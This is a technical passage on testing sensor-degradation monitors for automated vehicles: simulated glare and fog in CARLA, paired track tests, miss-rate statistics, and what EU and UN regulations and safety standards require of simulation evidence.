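Suppose the car is driving at 20 metres per second when glare begins, 120 metres before a stationary queue. A hedge hides the queue until it is 80 metres away. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 33 metres to stop, so it must start braking within 4.3 seconds of the glare beginning. The driver needs 1.5 seconds to react, so the lead time must be at least that long.

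The severity scale runs from 0 to 100%, where 100% is the strongest glare in the recordings. For simplicity, we assume that the monitor's score rises in proportion to severity and that the driving system stops detecting vehicles at 50% severity. The glare increases at a constant rate until it reaches its peak, then stays at that level. The table shows the calculated lead time for each combination of peak severity and onset.

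| Peak severity | Sudden onset | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.6 s | 2.1 s | 1.6 s | 1.1 s | 0.5 s |
| 80% | 2.2 s | 1.7 s | 1.1 s | 0.6 s | No failure |
| 60% | 1.4 s | 0.8 s | Alarm too late to brake | No failure | No failure |
| 55% | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm | No failure | No failure |

Sudden, full glare is the easiest kind to program, and it gives the longest lead time in the table. With a slower onset, the average takes longer to reach the threshold and the driver has too little time. If the onset is slow enough, the driving system detects the queue before the glare is strong enough to prevent detection. At 55% severity, the score never rises above 0.31, so the monitor gives no warning even though the driving system can't detect the queue. A test with only clear images and sudden, full glare would miss these failures.

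In a real test, the tester runs many different scenes for each cell and reports the miss rate as well as the lead time. The tester can start with a coarse grid and add runs where the results cross the limit. The tester also needs drives in the same glare without a queue, to count false alarms.

### Keep some degradation types unseen

Developers should set aside some types of degradation before they build the monitor and use them only in the final test. For example, they could develop it with fog and sun glare and save a smeared windscreen for the final test. Otherwise the monitor may learn to recognise the test's filters but fail on other kinds of degradation.

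The danger is clear in a CARLA experiment by Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*. Their driving agent uses a world model, a network that predicts how the situation will develop. The model's surprise measures how far a new observation moves its estimate away from its prediction:

surprise = KL(q ‖ p)

Here p is the predicted distribution of possible states and q is the distribution after the observation. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two are equal and grows as they differ more. High surprise may indicate a faulty sensor, but a pedestrian who steps out unexpectedly could also cause it.

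The agent had to handle a stop sign, turn right and drive on a four-lane road. The researchers corrupted its observations with random pixel noise, shifts in brightness and contrast, colour fringes, masked regions, and old frames repeated for several steps. They also added "glare" that turned the whole frame white.

In tests with several sensors, up to five failed at once. The program calculated each sensor's surprise separately, switched sensors off in order of surprise and kept the combination with the lowest value. The agent scored better than the comparison agents as more sensors failed. But at least one sensor always stayed intact, and some inputs were bird's-eye maps that showed surrounding vehicles or traffic lights directly. A real car has to estimate that information from its sensors.

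In tests with one sensor, the agent rejected frames that seemed corrupted and drove on the world model's predictions until it accepted a new frame. The researchers compared several ways to decide which frames to reject, including surprise and ResNet-18, an image classifier they trained on 200,000 observations with and without random pixel noise. The table gives the average driving scores (higher is better) on the four-lane road with 75% of the frames corrupted.

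| Corruption | Classifier trained on pixel noise | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixel noise | 572 | 242 |
| Masked regions | 484 | 276 |
| Colour fringes | −188 | 106 |
| Shifts in brightness and contrast | −466 | 72 |
| Whole-frame glare | −578 | 100 |

A developer who tested only with pixel noise and masked regions would have chosen the classifier, which did far worse in glare. The scores varied widely (±634 for the classifier in glare and ±131 for surprise), so the reversal in ranking matters more than the exact values.

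The main single-sensor method rejected a frame when the model's reconstruction error was more than five standard deviations above normal. On the four-lane road, this method scored highest for every type of corruption. Corrupting a larger share of frames generally did more harm than making the corruption stronger.

Such filters need few resources, are repeatable and suit closed-loop tests. However, the study does not compare them with a real camera, and it reports driving scores instead of a monitor's miss rate or lead time. An all-white frame is also unusually easy to recognise. Zollicoffer and colleagues found that their program consistently identified overexposed inputs, but real glare often covers only part of an image.

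Testers can add local faults, which degrade only part of a sensor's view. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses eight camera faults and five LiDAR faults in CARLA, including local flare, mud on the lens and a blocked LiDAR sector. For each frame, the program also produces a mask with values from 0 for an untouched pixel to 1 for a destroyed one, which gives the tester ground truth about the degradation.

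Tao and colleagues define severity as the average of the mask, so a flare that destroys 2% of the image has a severity of 2%, even if it hides the only pedestrian on the road. A tester should also record how much of each road user the flare covers. They evaluated on routes, random seeds and severities held back from training, but mostly on the same types of fault, which is easier than a test with unseen types. They caution that the faults do not fully model real sensor failures.

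### Repeat a sample physically

The tester then repeats some of the runs as paired tests on a track, with the real camera and a soft target in place of the queue. The sample should include combinations on both sides of the 1.5-second limit and some that the monitor passed easily, because only a pass in simulation can give false confidence.

Tests that use low sun are hard to schedule because the sun moves across the sky by about 15 degrees an hour, so each angle lasts only minutes. A strong lamp is easier to control, but the tester has to check that it produces the same overexposed area as the sun.

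Suppose full glare with a two-second onset gives a lead time of 0.9 seconds on the track and 1.6 seconds in simulation. The tester should compare the images and risk scores from both tests to see whether the simulated glare, the camera or the timing caused the difference. After correcting the model, the tester needs new track runs to check it, because the old ones were used to make the correction.

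### Why random noise in each frame is not volatility

Corrupting each frame independently makes the disturbances too short. Suppose glare blinds the camera in 5% of frames, at 20 frames a second. If each frame is corrupted independently, a blind episode lasts 1.05 frames on average, or about a twentieth of a second. Real glare that lasts two seconds covers 40 frames in a row, though the overall share of blind frames can still be 5%.

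The averaging monitor raises an alarm only when about 35 of the last 60 frames are blind. If frames are corrupted independently, three of the 60 are blind on average, and the count almost never reaches 35. The driving system is also little affected, because it can keep tracking a vehicle through one missing frame. The test therefore produces neither failures nor alarms, and the monitor appears to pass.

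A simple model with two states fixes the duration. In each frame, a clean camera becomes blind with probability a, and a blind one recovers with probability b. Then

average blind episode = 1/b frames, and share of blind frames = a/(a + b).

For two-second episodes that cover 5% of the time, b is 0.025 and a is about 0.0013. Glare now begins every 40 seconds on average, and 42% of the episodes last long enough for an alarm. The tester can add a gradual onset from the recordings. Replaying whole severity curves from recorded drives is even better, because they preserve irregular patterns such as sunlight between trees.

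Zollicoffer and colleagues' results also suggest that timing matters. When the program repeated old frames for longer, scores fell almost steadily in all three tasks. Pixel noise and brightness shifts had a less regular effect.

Neighbouring parts of an image also need to change together. *Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception* creates patchy fog by varying its density smoothly across the image at several scales, from small wisps to large banks. The average density stays within 5% of the chosen value. A tester could vary the density smoothly over time too, so that a fog bank drifts across the road instead of flickering.

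### Search for edge cases that could happen

A search program should vary the causes of degradation, such as the time of day, the car's direction and the dirt on the windscreen, and calculate the images from them. If it can change pixels freely, it will find patterns that defeat the monitor but that sunlight or a lens could never produce. In the small-car study by Stocco and colleagues, calculated patterns of this kind did more harm in simulation than on the real track.

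The search can use physical causes of degradation as its parameters and, like EvoEye's, choose new runs near those where the monitor's errors were large. The tester excludes contradictory combinations, such as strong glare under full cloud cover or any glare in a camera that faces away from the sun. The tester takes the limits for each parameter from recordings, which also show which parameters change together.

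A combination of conditions may be possible even if nobody has recorded it. Low sun during a shower, for example, is rare but does occur, and it combines drops on the windscreen with reflections from the wet road. The tester should keep such cases and give them priority in the physical tests. But failures found by a search should not count towards the overall miss rate, because the search is designed to find failures.

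### Better LiDAR models for CARLA

CARLA removes LiDAR points at random, whereas a real LiDAR often loses them on particular surfaces, such as car windows. *Learning to Simulate Realistic LiDARs* (Guillard, Vemprala and colleagues, 2022) describes a network trained on paired camera images and LiDAR scans from two public datasets. The network predicts from an image alone which surfaces return no points and how strong the echoes from other surfaces are. When applied to CARLA, it removes points on windows and gives number plates a strong echo.

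The researchers checked the altered scans by training a second network on them to find vehicles. They report that it did better than when trained on ordinary simulated scans. This shows that the scans are useful for training, but not that each missing point is correct. The network that alters the scans does not model fog or false points. A tester who combines it with glare must give it CARLA's clean image, because glare in the image could make it remove LiDAR points wrongly.

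*Realistic Rainy Weather Simulation for LiDARs in CARLA Simulator* adds false LiDAR points from spray. The amount of water from an emitter at the rear wheels depends on the vehicle's speed, the water depth and the tyre grooves. The volume carried by the grooves is proportional to speed. Wind, gravity and turbulence then move the droplets, which disappear when they hit an object or after 1.5 seconds.

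The researchers noticed in real recordings that potholes break the spray into separate clouds, so this model varies the water volume over time between 0.5 and 1.5 times its calculated value. The paper does not report fitting the length of these bursts to the recordings, and the model does not include the spray's effect on the camera.

To check the simulation's realism, the researchers trained one vehicle detector on sunny scans plus real rainy scans and another on sunny scans plus simulated rainy ones, then tested both on real rain. The detector trained with simulated rain scored higher in three dimensions, at 78.5 against 76.1, when a detection needed an overlap of at least 50% to count as correct. It scored lower, at 36.4 against 38.6, when the required overlap was 70%. The simulated spray is therefore about as useful for training as a small amount of real rain. The scores do not measure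 whether a monitor would raise its alarms at the right moments.

In their master's thesis, *Real-Time LiDAR Sensor Modeling*, Zhou and Garau Chen (2026) compared simulated LiDAR intensity with measurements, using a CARLA copy of the AstaZero proving ground in Sweden. Their model calculates the strength of each echo from the distance, the surface material and the angle of the laser. A fitted curve then converts the result into the reflectivity values that the real sensor outputs.

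The researchers measured the remaining error with the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which values have to shift to turn one distribution into the other. On a dry track, the distance fell from 0.70 with the basic model to 0.12 with the physical calculation and 0.016 with the fitted curve. On runs that the researchers had not used for fitting, the distance with the fitted curve was 0.011 in dry conditions and 0.017 in wet ones.

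The results were less favourable on the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions without overlap. It was still 0.38 and 0.57 on the new runs. Zhou and Garau Chen explain that this measure penalises even small shifts between narrow peaks. They also say that their results are not a full physical validation of the sensor.

The simulated road on the wet track is evenly wet, but real wet roads have puddles, which reflect the laser away from the sensor and leave dark patches in the scan. A monitor that treats missing road echoes as a sign of a blind LiDAR might raise false alarms at these puddles, and the simulation would not reveal this problem.

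### Corruption benchmarks and rebuilt drives

Testers can also apply filters to recorded images, which already contain real streets and real camera noise. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) checked whether performance on such filtered images predicts performance in real bad weather. They tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene and were trained only on the Cityscapes dataset. The test images were Cityscapes images with 15 types of artificial corruption and real images of night, fog, rain and snow.

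| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation between the networks' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All four conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

A high correlation means that networks that do well on the artificial images also tend to do well on the real ones, but their scores on the two can still differ. The filters can therefore help rank networks roughly, but they can't be used to estimate a miss rate. Scores on artificial fog predicted only about 12% of the variation in scores on real fog, less than for frost. Realism therefore has to be checked for each condition, and this study did not test sun glare. Recorded images also do not change when the car brakes or steers.

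Rebuilding a recorded drive as a simulation restores that feedback. *DriveE2E* (2025) recreates 15 real intersections in CARLA and replays 800 traffic scenarios in them, all recorded by roadside sensors. This traffic is more realistic than scripted traffic, but the other road users repeat their recorded movements even if the test car stops in front of them. A rear-end collision after an emergency stop may therefore be poor evidence of how real drivers would react. CARLA still renders the images, so the sensor data is no more realistic than in a scripted test.

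Neural reconstruction, as in the NuRec tool for CARLA, also makes the images more realistic because it builds the scene from recordings. For a glare test, the recorded drive should be free of glare, because the reconstruction may treat a flare that arises in the lens and moves with the camera as a bright object in the street. The tester can add measured glare after the scene is rendered. Lambertenghi and colleagues stress that such images remain synthetic even when a network has learned their appearance from real data. To check them, a tester can leave part of the recorded drive out of the reconstruction and compare the monitor's scores on those real frames with its scores on the reconstructed ones.

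### Hardware, chambers, tracks and silent running

Physical tests replace parts of the simulation with real ones. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the car's own computer processes simulated data. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real car drives while some or all of its surroundings are virtual. In silent running, the monitor operates in ordinary road vehicles and records its alarms without warning the driver or controlling the vehicle.

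| Test | What it adds | What it still omits | How to check its realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware in the loop | Real computing delays | The lens and image sensor, if the data enter after them | Compare delays with those logged in the car |
| Vehicle in the loop | Real braking and steering | Real sensor data from the virtual traffic | Compare braking and sensor data with a fully physical run |
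| Fog chamber | Real droplets between the sensor and its target | High speeds, long distances, uneven natural fog | Measure visibility and droplet size |
| Test track | Sun, lens, car and road together | Ordinary traffic and rare weather | Compare glare and visibility with road recordings |
| Silent running | Ordinary roads, dirt and ageing | The effect of an alarm on the drive | Check whether the routes and seasons cover the operating domain |

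Hardware-in-the-loop testing would be useful for the glare example if the car's computer processed overexposed images more slowly. For full glare with a two-second onset, a 0.2-second delay would reduce the lead time from 1.6 to 1.4 seconds, which is below the limit. A tester can include the lens by placing a screen in front of the camera, but a screen is far dimmer than the sun and can't overexpose the image in the same way.

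A fog chamber can supply measurements for a fog model but is no use for the glare test. The chamber and car-park experiments by Bijelic, Ikeda and their colleagues used targets within 25 metres. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers that distance in 1.25 seconds, so a space that size can be used to test whether a sensor detects a target, but not how a fast car responds to an alarm.

Silent running shows how often the monitor would raise an alarm in ordinary glare, but if the car records only when the monitor raises an alarm, the recordings will not include glare that the monitor missed. The car should also record at random times and whenever the driver intervenes. People can then check the recordings for missed glare and use them to add new glare strengths, onsets and durations to the simulation. This takes a lot of driving. If low sun causes glare 1% of the time on the road, 1,000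 hours of silent running contain only about 10 hours of glare.

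## What evidence should support a deployment claim?

A claim that a car is safe enough for public roads needs physical tests in the conditions it will drive in, simulation results that agree with those tests, and data from a cautious first release. Weaker claims need less evidence, as long as they don't go beyond what the tests showed. EU law forbids approving a fully automated vehicle based on simulation alone, but it sets no limit on the share of failures that a safety monitor may miss.

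### A ladder of claims

The table lists claims from weakest to strongest. The sample wording uses invented results for a camera monitor in a car that a driver supervises.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Accurate wording |
|---|---|---|
| It works in these simulated scenes | A result for each scene, with the CARLA version and sensor settings | "In 300 different CARLA scenes in clear daylight, the monitor left at least 1.5 seconds of lead time before every failure." |
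| It copes with this degradation in simulation | Runs at several strengths and onsets, with the degradation fitted to recordings | "In simulated low sun, it missed 12% of failures." |
| The simulation predicts physical results in these conditions | Paired tests, including scenes that the monitor passed in simulation | "In 100 paired tests in low sun, simulation and track agreed in 89." |
| It has this miss rate in these physical conditions | Physical failures that represent the stated conditions, and a margin of error | "In low sun on the track, it missed about 18% of failures, give or take 6 percentage points." |
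| It raises few false alarms in ordinary driving | Silent running on the intended roads in all relevant seasons | "In 1,000 hours on country roads between March and October, it raised 40 false alarms." |
| The car keeps risk below a stated level in this operating domain | All of the above, plus the driving system's failure rate, tests of the fallback and data from service | "On these roads by day, at up to 80 km/h and with visibility above 200 metres, the car has fewer than one injury crash per 100,000 hours, with 95% confidence." |

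The last claim is about the whole car, so a low miss rate can't support it alone. If every missed failure ends in a crash, the crash rate is

crashes per hour = F·(m + (1 − m)·u) + A·h,

where F is the number of driving-system failures per hour, m the miss rate, u the share of timely alarms after which the fallback still doesn't prevent the crash, A the number of false alarms per hour, and h the chance that a false alarm causes a crash.

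Suppose the driving system fails once in 1,000 hours, the monitor misses 5% of failures, and the fallback fails after 2% of timely alarms. The monitor also raises 40 false alarms per 1,000 hours, and one in 1,000 of these leads to a rear-end collision. The car then crashes about once in 9,200 hours, and false alarms cause more than a third of the crashes. If a developer lowers the alarm threshold so that misses halve but false alarms triple, the crash rate rises by about half.

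### What EU law asks of simulation

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets binding rules for approving fully automated vehicles in the EU. It covers vehicles that drive in a predefined area, travel along a fixed route or park themselves. It does not cover Tesla's FSD (Supervised), which needs a supervising driver.

A manufacturer who wants to use simulation as evidence has to establish its credibility in a "simulation handbook". The handbook has to cover what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its software is sound, whether the staff are competent to use it, and whether it suits the vehicle's operating domain. For a simulated glare test, the main steps would be to

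1. state the purpose of the simulation and what it leaves out, such as dirt on the lens,
2. check the code for errors and find the inputs that affect the results most, such as how quickly the glare builds up,
3. compare simulated and physical results, for instance detection rates or the moment of braking, and justify the difference that the manufacturer considers tolerable,
4. estimate the uncertainty that comes from the recordings, the fitted values and the choice of model, and calculate its effect on the results,
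5. add a safety margin that reflects this uncertainty.

The regulation suggests comparing different modelling approaches to assess the uncertainty from the choice of model. The two versions of Teufel and colleagues' fog model show how large this uncertainty can be. The safety margin can be a simple correction. For example, if simulated lead times are up to 0.7 seconds longer than those on the track, and the driver needs 1.5 seconds, the manufacturer should accept only simulated lead times of at least 2.2 seconds.

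The regulation leaves the manufacturer to propose a minimum level of agreement between simulation and reality. The approval authority assesses the documents and may run its own physical tests. The manufacturer must also keep every simulator version that produced data for the approval, and be able to repeat exactly any run with random elements. CARLA's unintended variation makes exact repetition hard.

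Even a credible simulator can't replace physical tests. The authority must conduct or witness tests of lane keeping, collision avoidance and other manoeuvres in the operating domain. The tests must cover different environmental conditions, but not every possible one. For conditions the tests don't cover, the manufacturer must use other evidence to satisfy the authority that the vehicle remains under safe control. An approved vehicle may therefore drive in a kind of fog that no physical test has covered.

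### What the EU regulation requires of a monitor

The regulation requires the vehicle to do much of what a degradation monitor does. The vehicle must recognise rain, snow, fog and light levels, detect when conditions no longer fit its operating domain, and anticipate leaving that domain. It must also diagnose its own faults and judge whether it can still drive.

The vehicle has to come to a safe stop at the edge of its domain, normally without braking harder than 4 metres per second squared. From 90 km/h, such a stop takes 78 metres. If the vehicle detects fog only once visibility has fallen to 60 metres, it can't stop this gently within the distance it can see.

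Other passages address false alarms by requiring tests to confirm that the vehicle does not block its lane with too many safe stops or brake hard for a harmless object such as a manhole cover. But the European Commission sets no maximum miss rate or false-alarm rate, so a vehicle could pass the required tests even if nobody has measured its monitor's miss rate in low sun.

The collision rules imply how quickly a system must react. When another vehicle cuts in and the gap closes at 60 km/h, an ordinary car must avoid the collision if more than 1.64 seconds remain before impact. The underlying formula allows 0.1 seconds to start braking. A monitor that averages its score over three seconds and takes 1.7 seconds to raise an alarm would be too slow here. It could still warn of dirt or fog, while a faster monitor handled sudden obstacles.

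### The UN rules in late 2026

A UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One text, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The other, parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for countries, including the United States, that write such rules into their own national law.

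Regulation 185 is not yet binding. The UN Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). It counts as adopted unless enough countries object within six months, so it can't take effect before late January 2027. A UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects it to enter into force that month.

The global technical regulation requires simulation, track tests and tests in real traffic, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A late amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs would make manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. Manufacturers must also present a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to be sold. The law firm notes that the draft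 sets no single performance figure that every vehicle must reach.

This leaves manufacturers free to choose suitable evidence, but it makes the result depend on how critically the assessor reads the argument. If a safety case includes only the monitor's average miss rate, for example, the assessor could overlook a high miss rate in glare.

Regulators have not settled how far simulation can replace physical tests in other vehicle rules. A UN workshop discussed virtual testing as an optional alternative, and the open questions include credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins (GlobalAutoRegs). For driver assistance, UN Regulation 171 already has an annex on the credibility of simulation (EUR-Lex). In the United States, NHTSA's guidance on automated driving is voluntary, and the agency began collecting comments for an update on 31 July 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs).

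### ISO 21448 and UL 4600

ISO 21448 is an international standard for hazards that arise even when nothing is broken. For example, a camera that works as designed may still fail to show a pedestrian against low sun. This area is called the safety of the intended functionality. Another standard, ISO 26262, covers broken parts and software faults. Under ISO 21448, developers look for the conditions that trigger hazards and sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They aim to make both known and unknown hazardous scenarios rare enough.

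Simulation is most useful for known hazards. It can't reveal a hazard that its sensor models leave out, so finding unknown hazards also requires real driving.

UL 4600 is a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, first published in the United States in 2020. It requires a safety case to link each claim to an argument and evidence, but does not prescribe a test method or a number of test kilometres. The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim still holds once the product is in use. If a safety case claims that a monitor misses fewer than 5% of failures in glare, a suitable indicator would be how often drivers intervene in glare before any alarm.

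Both standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. EU law overlaps with ISO 21448 but does not require manufacturers to follow it. The law's definition of operational safety covers missed detections and disturbances from fog, rain and sunlight, and assessors must be competent in ISO/PAS 21448, the standard's predecessor.

| Rules | Binding? | Relevance to monitors |
|---|---|---|
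| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Yes, for the approval of fully automated vehicles | Requires the vehicle to recognise its limits and faults, but sets no miss rate |
| UN Regulation 185 | Not before late January 2027, and then in countries that apply it | Requires a safety case, which would have to cover any monitor it relies on |
| Global Technical Regulation 26 | Through national law | Same |
| ISO 21448 | No, unless a law or contract requires it | Covers the performance limits that a degradation monitor should detect |
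| UL 4600 | No, unless a law or contract requires it | Asks for evidence for each safety claim, including claims about monitors |

### How paired tests let simulation replace some physical ones

Simulation can reduce the number of physical tests when the same scenes tend to be difficult in both. Suppose a tester runs 100 scenes on a track and in simulation, and then simulates 10,000 scenes from the same operating domain. Each scene would end in a failure of the driving system without help. The paired tests come out as follows:

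| | Miss on the track | Alarm in time on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Miss in simulation | 12 | 3 |
| Alarm in time in simulation | 8 | 77 |

The monitor missed 20% of failures on the track and 15% in simulation. Across all 10,000 simulated scenes, it missed only 12%. The 100 paired scenes were therefore slightly harder than average, and the 20% is probably a little too high. The tester can correct it with

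estimate = P − b·(S_paired − S_all).

P is the miss rate on the track, and S_paired and S_all are the simulated miss rates in the paired scenes and in all scenes. The factor b is the track miss rate in the paired scenes that the monitor missed in simulation, minus the track miss rate in the other paired scenes. The monitor missed 12 of the first 15 scenes (80%) and 8 of the other 85 (9%) on the track, so b is about 0.71. The corrected miss rate is 20 − 0.71 × 3, or about 18%.

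The simulator's own estimate of 12% was much too low, but this does not invalidate the result. The formula uses only the difference between two simulated rates, so an error that shifts both by the same amount cancels out.

The correction also makes the estimate more precise. With n paired scenes, N simulated scenes in total and a correlation r between track and simulation results, the variance falls to

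1 − r² + r²·n/N

of what the physical tests alone would give. When N is very large, this is 1 − r², and the n paired scenes are worth n/(1 − r²) physical ones. The table gives the value of 100 paired scenes.

| Correlation r | Worth with unlimited simulation | Worth with 1,000 simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 | 109 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 129 |
| 0.7 | 196 | 179 |
| 0.9 | 526 | 369 |

In the example, r is 0.63, so the 100 pairs give about as much precision as 165 physical tests, and the margin of error shrinks from 8 to 6 percentage points. The pass-or-fail results of Stocco and colleagues' small car have about the same correlation. At r = 0.3, even unlimited simulation saves only ten physical tests, so improving the simulator would be a better use of time than running it more often.

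All this assumes that the paired scenes represent the operating domain. If the tester chose 100 sunny scenes, the correction would be right for sunshine but could be badly wrong for fog, even if the simulator ran many foggy scenes. The tester should therefore draw the scenes at random from the domain, or draw a known number from each kind of weather and weight each kind's results by how many failures occur in that weather.

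The correlation is an estimate. If 100 pairs give r = 0.3, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. If the monitor misses nothing in the physical tests, the tester can't calculate a correlation between misses but can still compare lead times, which vary even when every alarm is in time.

### The mileage argument

Simulation is attractive partly because road tests can't practically establish how often a self-driving car kills someone. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation calculated that a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles (440 million kilometres) without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

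Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, because an estimate this precise requires nearly 100 recorded deaths. Lambertenghi and colleagues add that a change to the software can require new evidence, so the car might be out of date long before the test was finished.

The EU regulation leads to a similar figure. The regulation's indicative limit for bringing such vehicles to market is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, though manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. By the rule of three, showing this from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would need five and a half years to complete those hours.

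Kalra and Paddock show that road driving before release gives too little information about deaths, but that doesn't justify relying on simulation instead, because a simulator may also estimate them wrongly. A billion simulated kilometres without lens dirt, for example, contain no information about lens dirt. Kalra and Paddock called for other test methods alongside real driving, and for regulation that can adapt as experience grows, because some uncertainty would remain when the cars were released.

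Combining several kinds of evidence makes a deployment claim easier to support. Driving-system failures are far more frequent than deaths, so the monitor's miss rate is easier to measure than the death rate. A tester who stages 59 independent failures on a track and sees no miss can claim a miss rate below 5% for those conditions. The failure rate can come from supervised driving, the effect of the fallback from track tests, and the false-alarm rate from silent running. The crash formula then combines these measurements.

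However, low sun can worsen several of these parts at once, so multiplying their averages would underestimate the risk, as with the shared dirty lens. The developer therefore has to calculate the risk separately for each condition and check the total against data from service.

### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer starts with few vehicles in a narrow operating domain and expands only when the results justify it. Each stage provides data that earlier tests could not, and the small number of vehicles limits the harm if the safety case is wrong.

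EU law contains a version of this. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to introduce driverless vehicles under a small-series scheme, which allows at most 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step towards removing this limit for automated valet parking, where vehicles may drive at no more than 30 km/h. It adds tests for this use but does not change the rules on simulation.

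A staged release tests the car on people who never agreed to take part. Counting deaths would also be a very slow way to find out that the car is dangerous. After one million hours without a death, the true rate could still be three per million hours, which is 30 times the EU's indicative limit. Another million hours at that rate would kill three people on average. The developer therefore needs strong evidence from simulation and track tests before the first stage, and then has to monitor events that occur much more often than deaths.

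Relevant events for a monitor include late alarms, failures without an alarm, and drives that continue outside the operating domain. The developer should decide in advance what result would stop the deployment from expanding. For example, a developer who has claimed a miss rate below 5% might agree to stop after three misses in the first 20 failures. If the true miss rate were 5%, three or more misses would occur only about 8% of the time.

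EU manufacturers must report serious crashes without delay. They have one month to report cases where a vehicle drove outside its operating domain or failed to reach a safe stop, if those cases need a remedy. They must also report yearly on the vehicle's performance. A car that fails to recognise fog and keeps driving belongs in these reports, but the weather may be listed as clear in its own records. Finding such cases requires the same random recordings as silent running.

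### Operating limits for untested degradation

Some degradations will remain untested when a developer wants to release a car. A cautious calculation treats every failure in an untested condition as a miss. If the monitor misses a share c of failures in tested conditions, and a share s of all failures occurs in untested ones, the overall miss rate could be as high as

(1 − s)·c + s.

With c at 1% and s at 5%, the result is about 6%. A developer who wants to claim a miss rate below 5% would have to reduce s to 4% or less, either by testing more conditions or by keeping the car out of untested ones.

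Excluding a condition on paper is not enough, because a car that can't recognise dense fog will drive into it anyway. The best limits therefore don't rely on the sensor that the condition degrades:

| Untested condition | Possible limit | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun | No driving towards the sun when it is low, based on the date, time and direction of the road | Reflections from wet roads or windows |
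| Dense fog | No service when roadside instruments measure low visibility, and a lower speed limit near the threshold | Fog banks between the instruments |
| Dirty lens | Cleaning and a check against a test pattern before each trip | Mud that hits the lens during the trip |
| Ageing sensor | A fixed replacement date and regular calibration | Sensors that age faster than expected |

A speed limit can also create a margin. A car that starts braking after half a second and slows by 4 metres per second squared can stop within 60 metres from 72 km/h. If the developer has shown that the car detects obstacles at 60 metres in moderate fog, it may drive at up to 72 km/h in such fog. In denser fog, where nobody has measured the detection distance, the same limit would have no basis.

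When no reliable limit exists, the developer can keep an attentive driver in the car or delay the release on the roads concerned. A driver helps only with conditions that people can see, such as fog. Drivers can't see that a camera has shifted by one degree, so the car still needs a calibration check for that fault.

The published claim should state what was not tested along with the results. An accurate version might read: "The system is approved for these roads by day, at up to 72 km/h. It was tested in low sun and in fog with visibility down to 100 metres, but not in snow or with a smeared windscreen. The service stops when snow is forecast, and staff clean and check the cameras before each trip."
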